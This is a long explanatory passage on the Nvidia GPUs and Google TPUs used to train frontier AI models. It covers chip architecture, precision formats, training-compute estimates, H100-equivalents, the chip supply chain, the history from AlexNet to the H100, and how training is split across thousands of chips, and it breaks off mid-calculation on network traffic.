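# Nvidia data-centre GPUs and Google TPUs: the chips that train frontier AI models, and why governments regulate them

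## What a data-centre accelerator is and how its power is counted

A data-centre accelerator is a chip designed for the matrix arithmetic of neural networks that works in a data centre alongside hundreds or thousands of identical chips. Companies use accelerators to train AI models, which means adjusting a model's internal numbers until its outputs are good, and then to run the trained models for users, which is called inference. Most training of frontier models (the most capable ones of their day) uses either data-centre graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia, including the A100 and H100, or Google's tensor processing units (TPUs).

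Accelerators are expensive and very few firms can make them. *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research institute Epoch AI, reports that an H100 cost about $34,000 on its release in 2022 and that a single company based in Taiwan fabricates nearly all leading-edge AI chips. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and several governments place duties on developers whose models took more than a set amount of computation to train. Both kinds of rule depend on a number, either for a chip's computing power or for the computation used to train a model, so the units matter to lawyers as well as engineers.

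### Why neural networks need a special chip

A neural network consists of layers, each holding large tables of numbers called matrices. These numbers are the model's parameters. To process text, the computer turns each token (a word or a fragment of one) into a list of numbers, multiplies that list by the first layer's matrices, makes some small adjustments and passes the result to the next layer. Multiplying a list by a matrix means multiplying many pairs of numbers and adding up the products. Most of these steps do not depend on one another's results, so a machine with enough arithmetic units can do huge numbers of them at once.

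A central processing unit (CPU), the general-purpose processor in every computer, is poorly suited to this. Google Cloud's *TPU architecture* attributes the problem to memory access, which is much slower than arithmetic. A CPU has to fetch values from memory and store the result back for every calculation. The same design lets it run any software, from a word processor to the controls of a rocket engine.

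A GPU has thousands of arithmetic units that work in parallel. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images, which, like training an AI model, takes many similar calculations. Google estimates that a GPU does roughly ten times as much work as a CPU on a typical training job. Its ordinary arithmetic units must still read their inputs from storage on the chip and write their results back for each calculation.

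Google designed the TPU to avoid most of that traffic. The chip has a square grid of units at its centre, 128 by 128 in older versions and 256 by 256 in recent ones. Each unit multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. The chip loads a block of parameters into the grid and then streams the data through. Each unit passes its running total to its neighbour, without sending it back to memory, until the finished sums come out at the far edge. Engineers call this a systolic array. A TPU cannot run general software such as a word processor, but the first version had more than 100 times as many multiply-and-add units as a CPU, according to *In-Data Center Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*.

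Nvidia has since added dedicated blocks for matrix multiplication, called tensor cores, to its data-centre GPUs. On an H100, these do about seven times as many 16-bit operations per second as the chip's general-purpose units. As Grunewald and Phenicie point out in *How AI Chips Are Made*, Nvidia's chips, unlike TPUs, still carry features for unrelated work such as genomics.

### Speed and precision

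The basic unit of AI computation is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of numbers that can have a fractional part. A chip's speed is the number of these it performs per second, written FLOP/s. Manufacturers advertise the peak speed, which the chip would reach if all its relevant arithmetic units were busy all the time. The H100's peak is about 989 trillion FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers.

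A computer stores each value in a fixed number of bits, and more bits give more precision. Thirty-two bits hold about seven decimal digits, while four bits can distinguish only sixteen values. Shorter numbers are faster to process because the circuit that multiplies them is smaller and the same wiring carries more of them per second. Epoch AI's rough rule is that halving the precision doubles a chip's throughput. The H100 fits this rule well, with 1,979 trillion operations per second at 8 bits.

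Neural networks tolerate this rounding surprisingly well, partly because each output is a sum of thousands of products whose errors tend to cancel. Designers still use higher precision for some steps. Google's TPUs multiply 16-bit numbers but keep the running totals in 32 bits, and Nvidia built the H100 to switch between 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic layer by layer. Nvidia's later B200 has a 4-bit mode with a peak of 9,000 trillion operations per second, according to *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, a set of chip profiles from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis. Having already gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4, the industry has little room left to use smaller numbers.

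Nvidia's data sheet for the H100 lists 3,958 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, twice the figure above. The number has an asterisk because it applies only to "sparse" matrices, in which half the entries are zeros that the chip can skip. Analysts generally use the lower, "dense" figure.

### Memory, links and clusters

Accelerators need a fast supply of data for their arithmetic units, so they carry high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips in the same package as the processor. Bandwidth is the amount of data moved per second, and an H100's memory delivers 3.35 trillion bytes per second. The arithmetic units can still process data faster than the memory delivers it. According to *What is your GPU*, a guide from the Belgian chip-research institute imec, a B200 must perform about 280 operations for every byte it fetches to keep its arithmetic units busy.

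Whether a job does enough operations per byte to keep the chip busy depends on what is being multiplied. Multiplying two matrices with N rows and N columns takes about 2N³ operations but involves only 3N² numbers, counting the result. At two bytes per number, that is N/3 operations per byte, so matrices a thousand numbers wide yield about 333, which is enough. Multiplying a matrix by a single list of numbers yields only about one operation per byte, which leaves almost the whole chip idle. Training processes many tokens together, so it mostly resembles multiplying two matrices. A chatbot that writes one token at a time for a handful of users is much closer to multiplying a matrix by a single list, which is why memory bandwidth tends to matter more for inference than for training.

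Memory also has to be large. A model with 100 billion parameters at 16 bits each occupies 200 gigabytes, and an H100 holds 80. Training needs several times that, because the computer also has to store corrections to the parameters. Developers therefore split a model across many chips, each holding some of the layers or a slice of every matrix. They also give different groups of chips different portions of the training text, and the groups must pool their corrections before the next step. Both methods require chips to exchange data constantly.

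The links that carry this flow are called the interconnect. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* explains that they need high bandwidth so that chips do not spend too much of a training run waiting. A cluster is a group of accelerators that work on one job over such links. Google calls a block of TPUs on a shared specialised network a pod. A single job can also run across several groups of TPUs, using the fast links within each group and the ordinary data-centre network between groups.

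A data-centre accelerator also differs from a gaming GPU, which may come from the same company, mainly in its memory and interconnect. Nvidia's top gaming card, the RTX 5090, has 32 gigabytes of memory and a 16-bit speed of 209.5 trillion FLOP/s, according to Codesota's online hardware register, *Silicon, priced honestly* (2026). That is about a fifth of the H100's speed, and enough to run a small model at home. But the card uses ordinary graphics memory instead of HBM, and it connects to other cards only through the computer's standard expansion slot, while an H100 has dedicated links with about seven times the slot's capacity. These limits would make it hard to train one large model on even ten thousand gaming cards, despite their combined speed.

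### How much computation a model takes

Training compute is the total number of operations that go into training a model. A simple formula gives a good estimate, and EleutherAI's *Transformer Math*, a guide from a non-profit research group, sets it out for the transformer, the design behind today's language models:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, P the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training text. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Two of these are the multiplication and addition that each parameter takes part in as the token passes through the network. The computer then works backwards from the error in the output to find how each parameter should change. This backward pass takes about four operations per parameter, because at every layer the computer must work out both the correction to the parameters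 and the error to pass to the layer before.

The formula is an approximation that leaves out the computation for attention, the step in which a transformer compares tokens with one another. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* therefore limits it to training on shorter texts, and also to "dense" models, in which every token uses every parameter. For models that send each token through only some of their parameters, P should count only the parameters each token uses.

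Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens of text takes about 10^25 FLOP (6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13). How long that takes also depends on utilisation, the share of peak speed that a real training run achieves. Utilisation is always below 100% because chips wait for memory and for each other, hardware breaks down, and some of the work is not matrix multiplication. At an assumed 40%, an H100 delivers about 396 trillion useful operations per second, so one chip would need about 25 billion seconds, or 800 years, and 10,000 chips would need 29 days.

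The run time is inversely proportional to utilisation. At 20% the same run takes two months, and at an unattainable 100% it takes 12 days. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic would halve the time if utilisation stayed the same. More chips also shorten the run, but only if the interconnect is fast enough. The run uses about seven million chip-hours. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts one-year H100 rentals during 2024 in the low $2s an hour, so the run would cost roughly $15 million, excluding failed attempts, preliminary experiments and salaries.

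### The H100-equivalent

Companies own chips of different makes and ages, so the number of chips is a poor measure of their total computing power. Analysts often convert the mixture into H100-equivalents (H100e). *AI Chip Sales*, a public database from Epoch AI, calculates these by dividing a chip's peak dense 8-bit speed by the H100's 1,979 trillion operations per second, then multiplying by the number of chips. Each seventh-generation TPU counts as about 2.3 H100e, and each Amazon Trainium2 as about two-thirds of one. Epoch AI chose 8 bits because it believes the leading laboratories now widely use that precision. It argues that the choice seldom changes the ratios much, but it does matter for 4-bit work, because the B200 runs twice as fast at 4 bits as at 8, while the H100 has no 4-bit mode and gains nothing. US export rules use a related measure, total processing performance, which multiplies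 a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it processes.

Epoch AI itself calls the unit "an imperfect proxy", and it omits differences between chips that can be large, most plainly in memory. Nvidia's H200 counts as exactly 1.00 H100e because it has the same arithmetic speed as the H100, but it has 141 gigabytes of memory against 80, and 4.8 trillion bytes per second of memory bandwidth against 3.35 trillion. Those are substantial gains for a company that serves chatbots. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, calls the H200 "essentially a memory-heavy version" of the older chip in its analysis of H200 exports. In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced a separate index for inference that includes memory and communication between chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that, by that index, the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks in many steps) grew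 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

H100e totals also don't account for interconnect. A hundred thousand H100e in one cluster can train a frontier model, but the same number scattered across a thousand server rooms would be very hard to use that way.

The effect of software is harder to quantify. The MI300X, a chip from Nvidia's rival AMD, has a 16-bit peak of about 1,307 trillion FLOP/s and 192 gigabytes of memory, according to *Hardware Assumptions and Units*, a reference page for engineers. Both figures are well above the H100's. Patel, Nishball and Knuhtsen (2024), in *MI300X vs H100 vs H200 Benchmark Part 1*, tested the MI300X for five months and found that its specifications did not represent what a user could expect in practice. In their subtitle, they attribute much of Nvidia's advantage to CUDA, the company's programming software, for which most AI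 developers already write their code. H100-equivalents therefore give a fair idea of the rough size of a company's or country's stock of chips, but they are too imprecise to show small differences between stocks of different makes.

### Who makes, owns and uses the chips

Several kinds of company are involved in getting from a chip design to a finished AI model. Companies such as Nvidia design chips but do not manufacture them. Google shares the design of its TPUs with the American chip company Broadcom. Google lays out the general architecture, and Broadcom turns it into a physical design and places the orders, according to *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025).

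Those orders go to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), whose factories print the circuits onto discs of silicon. Almost every designer depends on this one company in Taiwan. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make most of the HBM and ship it to TSMC, which joins it to the processor in a single package. In late 2025 the supply of HBM was perhaps the tightest limit on how many accelerators the world could produce. TSMC and the memory makers rely on specialised machinery, and ASML of the Netherlands is the only supplier of machines for the most demanding step, printing the finest features with extreme ultraviolet light.

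Most finished chips go to companies that own data centres, many of which rent out computing power as a cloud service. These include Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, a smaller firm whose main business is renting out accelerators. The model developer, which decides what to train and how, is often a separate company. Epoch AI finds that cloud partners own virtually all the capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use. Google, by contrast, designs TPUs, owns data centres full of them, trains its own models there and rents some of the capacity to Anthropic, a direct competitor. A developer that rents chips never takes possession of them and can work from another country.

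## 2006 to 2019: graphics cards take up neural networks and Google builds its own chip

In 2006 Nvidia introduced CUDA, a programming system that lets general software run on its graphics chips. Researchers had already tried scientific calculations on graphics cards, but they had to express each problem as a drawing task and store their numbers as pixel colours. With CUDA they could write a function in a variant of the C language and have the chip run thousands of copies in parallel, each on different data. CUDA worked on cheap gaming cards as well as professional ones, so a graduate student could afford to experiment.

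Neural networks were an old and rather unfashionable method at the time. In *The Deep Learning Revolution and Its Implications for Computer Architecture*, Dean (2019), a senior engineer at Google, traces many of the main ideas to the 1960s through the 1990s. Dean explains that computers could then handle only very small problems, so most researchers moved on to other methods. The arithmetic speed of GPUs was one of the main reasons they returned to neural networks.

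### AlexNet

The turning point was the 2012 ImageNet contest. Contestants received about 1.2 million photographs sorted into 1,000 categories and had to write a program that could label new ones. Programs were usually scored by top-5 error, the share of photographs for which the right label was not among the program's five best guesses. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* describes AlexNet, the network that Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton entered from the University of Toronto. It had 60 million parameters and was convolutional, meaning it slid small filters across the image to detect patterns wherever they occurred.

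The team trained it on two Nvidia GTX 580s, gaming cards that sold for about $500 each. The network did not fit in a single card's 3 gigabytes of memory, so the team put half of the neurons on each card and let the cards exchange data only at certain layers. Training took five to six days and roughly 4.6 × 10^17 FLOP. That total assumes about 1.43 billion FLOP per image, tripled to include the backward pass, for 1.2 million images and 90 passes through the set. These figures imply that the cards ran at about 30% utilisation. An H100 at 40% utilisation could do the same work in 20 minutes.

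A variant of the network won with a top-5 error of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. According to Dean, no other team used a neural network that year, but the vast majority of entries did in 2013, when the winning error fell to 11.7%. By 2017 it was down to 2.3%. A person who had practised for about 20 hours got roughly 5% of the images wrong.

Hardware was only part of the reason the network did well. The ImageNet dataset was new, and Krizhevsky and colleagues used a simpler kind of artificial neuron. In a test, a small network built with it reached a given accuracy six times faster than one built with the standard kind. But they wrote that GPU memory and the time they were willing to spend on training were the main limits on the network's size, and they expected better results simply from faster GPUs and bigger datasets. They published their GPU code, cuda-convnet, for others to build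 on, but it ran only on Nvidia's chips because it was written in CUDA.

### Google's first TPU

Google's problem was running trained networks for hundreds of millions of users. Jouppi, Young and colleagues (2017) report in *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* that the company had discussed special chips since 2006 but had concluded that the few suitable applications could run almost for free on spare capacity in its data centres. In 2013 it projected that its data centres would have to double if people used voice search for three minutes a day and the neural networks for speech recognition ran on conventional CPUs.

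Google therefore began a rushed project to build a chip for inference only, aiming for ten times the cost-performance of a GPU, and bought GPUs for training. The team took 15 months to design, build and install the first TPU, which entered service in 2015. To save time, the team put the chip on a card that plugged into existing servers and had the server send it instructions. The chip used only about a dozen types of instruction, and control circuits took up 2% of it.

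The first TPU multiplied 8-bit whole numbers. Developers trained a network with floating-point numbers as usual and then rounded its parameters to 8 bits, a step called quantisation. An 8-bit whole-number multiplier can use a sixth of the energy and a sixth of the chip area of a 16-bit floating-point one, so Google could fit 65,536 of them in a grid of 256 by 256. Each unit in the grid did one multiplication and one addition per clock tick, and the chip ran at 700 million ticks per second, so its peak was 92 trillion operations per second.

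### A systolic array worked by hand

A two-by-two grid of units is enough to show how the array works. In this example, the input data has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and the parameters have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Multiplying the two matrices gives 1×5 + 2×7 = 19 as the first entry, and the full result has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50).

The chip first loads one parameter into each unit, with 5 and 6 in the top row and 7 and 8 in the bottom row, and the parameters stay there. Inputs then enter from the left and move one unit to the right every tick, while running totals move one unit down. The top row receives 1 and then 3. The bottom row receives 2 and then 4, starting one tick later so that each input meets the right running total.

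| Tick | Top left (holds 5) | Top right (holds 6) | Bottom left (holds 7) | Bottom right (holds 8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1×5 = 5 | idle | idle | idle |
| 2 | 3×5 = 15 | 1×6 = 6 | 5 + 2×7 = **19** | idle |
| 3 | idle | 3×6 = 18 | 15 + 4×7 = **43** | 6 + 2×8 = **22** |
| 4 | idle | idle | idle | 18 + 4×8 = **50** |

The four results, in bold, leave the bottom of the grid. The array does eight multiplications but reads only eight numbers from memory, the four parameters and the four inputs. A processor that fetched both numbers from memory for every multiplication would need 16 reads, and more if it also kept its running totals there.

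A larger grid saves a larger share of memory reads. Multiplying two N-by-N matrices takes N³ multiplications. A processor that fetches both numbers from memory for each multiplication makes 2N³ reads, while an N-by-N grid makes 2N², which is N times fewer. For the TPU's 256-by-256 grid, this means about 131,000 reads instead of 34 million. Jouppi and colleagues chose the design because reading from a large on-chip memory uses much more power than arithmetic does.

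A bigger grid can be slower, because more units may sit idle when a matrix does not fit. One of Google's networks used 600-by-600 matrices, which a 256-wide grid covers in nine blocks, taking 18 microseconds. A 512-wide grid would need four blocks, but each would take four times as long, for a total of 32 microseconds.

### How the first TPU compared

Jouppi and colleagues tested the TPU against the Intel Haswell CPU and the Nvidia K80 GPU that Google had in the same data centres in 2015. They ran six of Google's own applications, which represented 95% of its neural-network inference. The TPU was on average 29 times as fast as the CPU and 15 times as fast as one of the two processors on a K80 card, with each application weighted by how much Google used it. A server with TPUs did 17 to 34 times as much work per watt as a CPU server and 14 to 16 times as much as a GPU server. Excluding the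 host server's power, the TPU did 41 to 83 times as much work per watt as the CPU and 25 to 29 times as much as the GPU.

The speedup varied widely around these averages. On one image-recognition network the TPU was 71 times as fast as the CPU, but on one network for sequences such as speech it was only 1.2 times as fast, and no faster than the K80. The low results were caused by slow memory. The TPU could reach full speed only if a network needed about 1,350 multiply-and-add operations for every byte of parameters fetched, and four of the six applications needed 200 or fewer. The team calculated that the K80's type of memory would have roughly tripled the TPU's speed.

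The TPU also did better when users needed fast answers. In one application, 99% of requests had to finish within about 7 milliseconds. To meet that limit, the CPU and the GPU could process only 16 requests at a time, which kept them at 42% and 37% of their maximum throughput. The TPU could process 200 at a time and reached 80% of its maximum. The TPU could not be used for training, where the GPU would not have had this handicap because no user is waiting for an answer.

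Google's engineers were testing their own chip, and the CPU ran its programs in floating point while the TPU used 8-bit numbers. Jouppi and colleagues concede that if every CPU program also used 8 bits, the TPU's energy advantage over the CPU, excluding the host server, might fall from 41–83 times to 12–24 times. By the time they published, Nvidia had a newer inference GPU, the P40, which could perform up to 47 trillion 8-bit operations per second. The TPU's advantage of about ten times over the hardware of 2015 looks solid, but the exact multiples depend heavily on which applications and rival chips are compared.

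### Nvidia's tensor cores

Nvidia announced the V100 GPU at its conference on 10 May 2017 (Smith, 2017, *NVIDIA Volta Unveiled*). Its main novelty was the tensor core, which the hardware site HEXUS saw as a challenge to Google. The V100 was a commercial response to Google's TPU, but Nvidia may well have settled on tensor cores before it knew much about the TPU's design. Google first revealed the TPU in May 2016, a year before the V100 announcement, and Dean estimates that a chip project takes 18 to 24 months from its start to a working installation.

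A tensor core multiplies two 4×4 matrices and adds a third in each clock cycle, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia reveals Volta GV100 GPU and the Tesla V100*. Each of the 16 entries in the result takes four multiplications and four additions, which makes 128 operations per cycle. The V100 has 640 tensor cores, so at 1.455 billion cycles per second it does about 119 trillion operations per second. NVIDIA lists 125 trillion for the fastest version.

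The V100's small four-by-four blocks waste less of the chip on matrices whose sizes don't divide evenly into larger blocks. But each number that enters a block is used in only four products, compared with 256 in the first TPU's grid, so the V100 has to move more data around the chip to do the same arithmetic. The V100 also kept thousands of general-purpose units, which could run new kinds of neural network as researchers invented them.

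At 16 bits, the V100's peak speed was about six times that of NVIDIA's previous chip, the P100. NVIDIA advertised a twelvefold gain by comparing the V100's 16-bit tensor cores with the P100's 32-bit arithmetic. *NVIDIA Volta Architecture* (Larkin, 2018) lists the P100's 16-bit speed, 21 trillion operations per second, as its figure for inference. Memory bandwidth rose only from 720 to 900 billion bytes per second, so a program had to do more than 130 operations per byte to keep the V100 busy, compared with about 29 on the P100.

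### TPUs that could train

Google had started on a training chip in 2014. Norrie, Patil and colleagues (2020), in *Google's Training Chips Revealed*, list reasons why training is harder than inference. The backward pass adds computation, and the chip must keep intermediate results in memory until that pass uses them. The numbers need a wider range than 8-bit integers provide. Researchers keep changing their methods, so the chip has to be more programmable. For example, batch normalisation, a popular new technique, appeared in 2015 during the design work, and Google enlarged part of the chip to support it. Training also requires many chips to work together on one model, whereas separate inference requests can go to separate chips.

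The second-generation TPU (v2) entered service in 2017 and the third (v3) followed in 2018. Both used high-bandwidth memory, which removed the first version's bottleneck, and replaced the 256-by-256 grid with several 128-by-128 grids. In Google's simulations, four smaller grids did about 1.6 times as much useful work as one large grid on roughly the same area of silicon.

They also used a new number format, bfloat16, which Google had first developed to compress data sent between computers. A floating-point number has a sign, an exponent that sets its size and a fraction that holds its digits. The exponent determines the range of numbers the format can represent, and the fraction determines its precision.

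| Format | Sign bits | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Adders in the multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit (FP32) | 1 | 8 | 23 | 576 |
| Standard 16-bit (FP16) | 1 | 5 | 10 | 121 |
| bfloat16 | 1 | 8 | 7 | 64 |

Training involves many tiny corrections, for which range matters more than precision. FP16 rounds a correction of 0.00000001 to zero, while bfloat16 can store it. In exchange, bfloat16 is less precise and rounds 1.001 to 1. Engineers who train in FP16 usually avoid losing small corrections by multiplying the error by a large factor before the backward pass and dividing the results by that factor afterwards. *A Study of BFLOAT16 for Deep Learning Training* (2019) found that bfloat16 needed no such adjustments in networks for vision, speech, language and recommendations.

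Bfloat16 hardware is also cheaper to build, because a bfloat16 multiplier needs about half as many adders as an FP16 one, according to Dean's totals in the table. The number of adders grows with the square of the fraction's length, counting one extra digit that the format implies but does not store.

Google built the links between chips into the TPU. The chips were arranged in a square grid, each connected directly to four neighbours, with those at the edge connected to the opposite edge, a layout called a torus. After each training step, the chips added up their corrections to the model by passing partial sums along these links, without going through the host servers. A v2 pod had up to 256 chips. A v3 pod had 1,024, arranged 32 by 32, with a peak of more than 100 quadrillion operations per second. Nvidia's customers at the time connected GPUs with fast links inside each server and used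 a separate network between servers.

Pod size mattered because one v2 chip would have taken two to 16 months to train a single model for Google's products. Google tested six such models on a full v3 pod. Four ran at 96% to 99% of the speed that 1,024 perfectly coordinated chips would reach. The other two reached only 14% and 40%, because they spent much of their time looking up entries in large tables, which a fast matrix multiplier does not speed up. A single v3 chip was about as fast as a V100 on five standard training benchmarks in 2019.

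### Selling chips and renting them

By then the two companies had comparable hardware but quite different businesses. Nvidia sold its chips to anyone, including Google and its rivals in cloud computing. Google designed the TPU for its own services and used it only internally for the first three years. In February 2018 it began renting TPUs to outside customers through its cloud service, but it kept the chips in its own data centres until the mid-2020s. Customers who bought Nvidia's V100s could resell them or ship them to another country, while TPU customers had access only through an account that Google could close.

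Renting TPUs was often cheaper than renting Nvidia GPUs. Around 2020, Google's cloud charged between 1.6 and 2.9 times as much per hour for a V100 as for a v2 or v3 TPU. Google set both prices, so the gap may partly reflect its wish to attract customers to its own chip. Most developers still used Nvidia's chips, largely because of software.

CUDA lock-in is the growing difficulty of leaving Nvidia as a developer's code, tools and skills come to depend on CUDA. AlexNet needed custom-written GPU routines for convolution. From 2014 Nvidia supplied such routines in a library called cuDNN, alongside its cuBLAS library for matrix multiplication. Most researchers write Python in a framework such as PyTorch or Google's TensorFlow, which calls Nvidia's libraries, so they never write CUDA code themselves. A rival chip therefore needs its own fast version of every operation the framework offers, and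 TensorFlow had thousands.

Google's answer was XLA, a compiler (a program that translates code into instructions for a particular chip). XLA takes a model's whole list of operations and rebuilds it from basic ones, of which Google's engineers needed only 96. It also merges neighbouring steps, so that the next calculation can use the result of a matrix multiplication without it first being stored in memory. On the v2, merging alone made programs 1.8 to 6.3 times faster. The TPU has no automatic cache to keep frequently used data nearby, so the compiler has to schedule every movement of data in advance.

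JAX, a Python library that Google released in 2018, gives researchers a convenient way to use XLA. A researcher writes a model as an ordinary mathematical function. JAX records the function's operations, automatically derives the formulas for the backward pass and sends the result to XLA. Because XLA can also produce code for Nvidia's GPUs, the same JAX program can in principle run on either company's chips.

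The same model may not run equally fast on a GPU and a TPU. Nvidia's V100 GPU was nearly twice as fast as Google's v2 TPU on the standard benchmarks, but when Google tried its production models on the V100, the chip averaged only 0.4 times the v2's speed. The main cause was that Google's developers worked on TPUs every day and had never made the changes needed for 16-bit training on a GPU, so the V100 ran the models in much slower 32-bit arithmetic.

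## 2020 to 2024: the A100, the H100 and the TPUs that trained the first frontier models

Nvidia's next chip, the A100, removed much of the slowdown that Google's developers had faced on the V100, where their models ran in 32-bit arithmetic. The A100 can process 32-bit numbers in the TF32 format, which keeps the usual 8 exponent bits but only 10 of the 23 fraction bits (NVIDIA, 2020). Its tensor cores can multiply these shorter numbers, so an unchanged 32-bit program could run at up to 156 trillion FLOP/s, ten times the V100's 32-bit peak. Developers who already trained in 16 bits got a smaller speedup of about 2.5 times. They could also now use bfloat16, previously mainly a TPU format, at the same speed as FP16.

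Google put the TPU v4 into service in the same year, and the H100 followed in 2022. Most of the early frontier language models whose developers named their hardware were trained on these three chips. Newer lines such as Nvidia's Blackwell and Google's Ironwood have since succeeded them, but those training runs are still among the best public evidence of how many chips it takes to train a frontier model.

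### Six chips compared

Nvidia and Google published the specifications below. Computing speed is in trillions of dense operations per second, memory bandwidth in trillions of bytes per second, and link speed in billions of bytes per second, counting both directions.

| Chip | Year | 16-bit peak | 8-bit peak | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Link speed | Largest linked group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
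| Nvidia A100 | 2020 | 312 | 624 | 80 GB (40 GB at launch) | 2.04 | 600 | 16 |
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 989 | 1,979 | 80 GB | 3.35 | 900 | 8 (256 announced) |
| TPU v4 | 2020 | 275 | 275 | 32 GB | 1.20 | 600 | 4,096 |
| TPU v5e | 2023 | 197 | 393 | 16 GB | 0.80 | 400 | 256 |
| TPU v5p | 2023 | 459 | 459 or 918 | 95 GB | 2.77 | 1,200 | 8,960 |
| Trillium (TPU v6e) | 2024 | 918 | 1,836 | 32 GB | 1.64 | 800 | 256 |

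Nvidia's link speeds count traffic in both directions, but Google's don't always. Google Cloud's *Enabling next-generation AI workloads* advertised the v5p at 4,800 gigabits (600 gigabytes) per second, which counts only one direction and makes the chip look slower than the H100. Google Cloud's *TPU v5p*, the technical documentation for the same chip, counts both directions and gives 1,200 gigabytes per second, a third more than the H100.

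The two companies also mean different things by a linked group. Nvidia's figure is the number of GPUs that share NVLink, its own fast connection. Larger clusters join these groups through a network such as InfiniBand or Ethernet, which is several times slower. Google's figure is the number of chips in a whole pod, where each chip has fast links to its neighbours. A single job cannot always use the whole pod; on a v5p pod, the largest job can use 6,144 chips.

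Google built the v5e and Trillium as more economical chips with small pods. Google Cloud's *TPU v5e* describes a chip for both training and inference, connected in a flat grid of 256 chips. Trillium uses the same layout, according to Google Cloud's *TPU v6e*. Google announced Trillium on 14 May 2024 and advertised 4.7 times the peak speed of its predecessor, according to AIwire's *Google Announces Sixth-generation AI Chip, a TPU Called Trillium* (2024). The predecessor in that comparison is the v5e. Trillium has only twice the peak speed of the v5p, and a third of its memory.

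The 8-bit column mixes whole-number and floating-point arithmetic. The figures for the A100 and most of the TPUs are for whole numbers, which developers mainly use for inference. TweakTown's *Google's new Cloud TPU v5p chip for AI training* reported a figure of 918 from the v5p's launch, which is also for whole numbers. The v5p accepts 8-bit floating-point numbers but processes them no faster than 16-bit ones. On these specifications, only the H100 processed 8-bit floating-point numbers faster than 16-bit ones.

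Peak speeds are also a poor guide to actual performance. *TPU v4* (Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues, 2023) compares published benchmark results for the A100 and the TPU v4, using about 4,100 to 4,200 chips of each. The A100 has the higher 16-bit peak, yet the TPU v4 was 1.15 times as fast on a language model and 1.67 times as fast on an image model. In separate tests on 64 chips, the A100 also used 1.3 to 1.9 times as much power. Google's engineers wrote the paper about their own company's chip, and they left out the H100, which was already on sale. They said this was because Google writes such papers only after a chip has run production work for some time.

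### From the A100 to the H100

NVIDIA attributes the H100's speed gain over the A100 to four factors. The chip has 22% more processing blocks, each block does twice as much work per clock cycle, the clock is about 1.3 times as fast, and using 8-bit instead of 16-bit arithmetic doubles the speed again. Together these give the H100 a peak speed about six times the A100's 16-bit peak, or a little over three times if the developer stays with 16-bit arithmetic.

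An 8-bit floating-point number has one sign bit, which leaves seven bits to divide between range and precision. The H100 supports two formats that divide them differently. The first has four exponent bits and three fraction bits, so its values between 1 and 2 are 0.125 apart, and its maximum is 448. The second has five exponent bits and two fraction bits, so its values over the same interval are 0.25 apart, but it can represent magnitudes from about 0.000015 to 57,344. Developers commonly use the more precise format for the forward pass and the wider one for the errors in the backward pass, which vary much more in size. The H100's software also rescales each block of numbers to fit the format's range, much as engineers had done for FP16. The chip keeps the running totals in 16 or 32 bits.

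Developers were slow to use this mode for their largest models. Meta still trained Llama 3 405B in bfloat16 on its H100s in 2024. DeepSeek-V3, released at the end of that year, was the best-known early exception.

The H100 does 16-bit arithmetic 3.2 times as fast as the 80-gigabyte A100, but it has only about 1.6 times the memory bandwidth, and its NVLink connections to other GPUs are only 1.5 times as fast. To keep an H100 busy, a program therefore has to do about 295 operations for each byte it fetches from memory, compared with 153 on an A100. Maximum power rose from 400 to 700 watts, so the H100 does only about 1.8 times as much 16-bit arithmetic per watt.

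This makes Nvidia's larger claims hard to accept as general figures. At the H100's launch, Nvidia promised training up to nine times faster than on the A100, based on preliminary estimates. Some of these assumed an external switch, not yet on sale, that would extend NVLink to 256 GPUs. On a later product page, Nvidia claims up to four times faster training for GPT-3 and still labels the figure a projection.

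### How one model runs on thousands of chips

A common training recipe needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter. Llama 3 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, would therefore need about 6.5 trillion bytes, the memory of 81 H100s, before storing any intermediate results. Training it on 81 chips would also take decades, so developers use many more and combine several ways of dividing the work among them.

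In data parallelism, each chip or group of chips has a copy of the model and its own share of the training text. Once per step, the chips combine their corrections to the model, known as gradients. The amount of data they exchange depends on the model's number of parameters.

Tensor parallelism splits each matrix across chips. If a layer multiplies by one matrix and then by another, each of eight chips can hold an eighth of the columns of the first matrix and the matching eighth of the rows of the second. Each chip can then do both multiplications alone, but its result is only a partial sum. The eight chips have to add their partial sums before the next part of the network can start, and they can do little else in the meantime. A transformer needs this addition twice per layer in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass.

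Pipeline parallelism gives each chip a run of consecutive layers. Each chip sends its output to the chip with the next layers, and receives the error from that chip during the backward pass. The chips exchange little data, but the later ones sit idle until the first results reach them. With 16 chips in the pipeline and 16 pieces of text, a simple schedule takes 31 time slots, and each chip works in only 16 of them. Engineers reduce the idle time by sending more pieces through per training step, or by giving each chip several short runs of layers from different parts of the network.

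Meta used all of these methods at once. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes servers of eight H100s on an Ethernet network. Meta split each matrix across the eight GPUs in a server, split the layers across 16 servers, and ran 128 copies of that arrangement, using 16,384 GPUs in all. In each direction, the network could carry 50 gigabytes per second per GPU, while NVLink inside the server could carry 450.

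The model's published dimensions are enough for a rough estimate of the traffic. It has 126 layers, and each token passes between them as a list of 16,384 numbers. One step covered about 16 million tokens in sequences of 8,192, and at the speed Meta reported it took around six seconds. With two bytes per number, each GPU had to send approximately the following:

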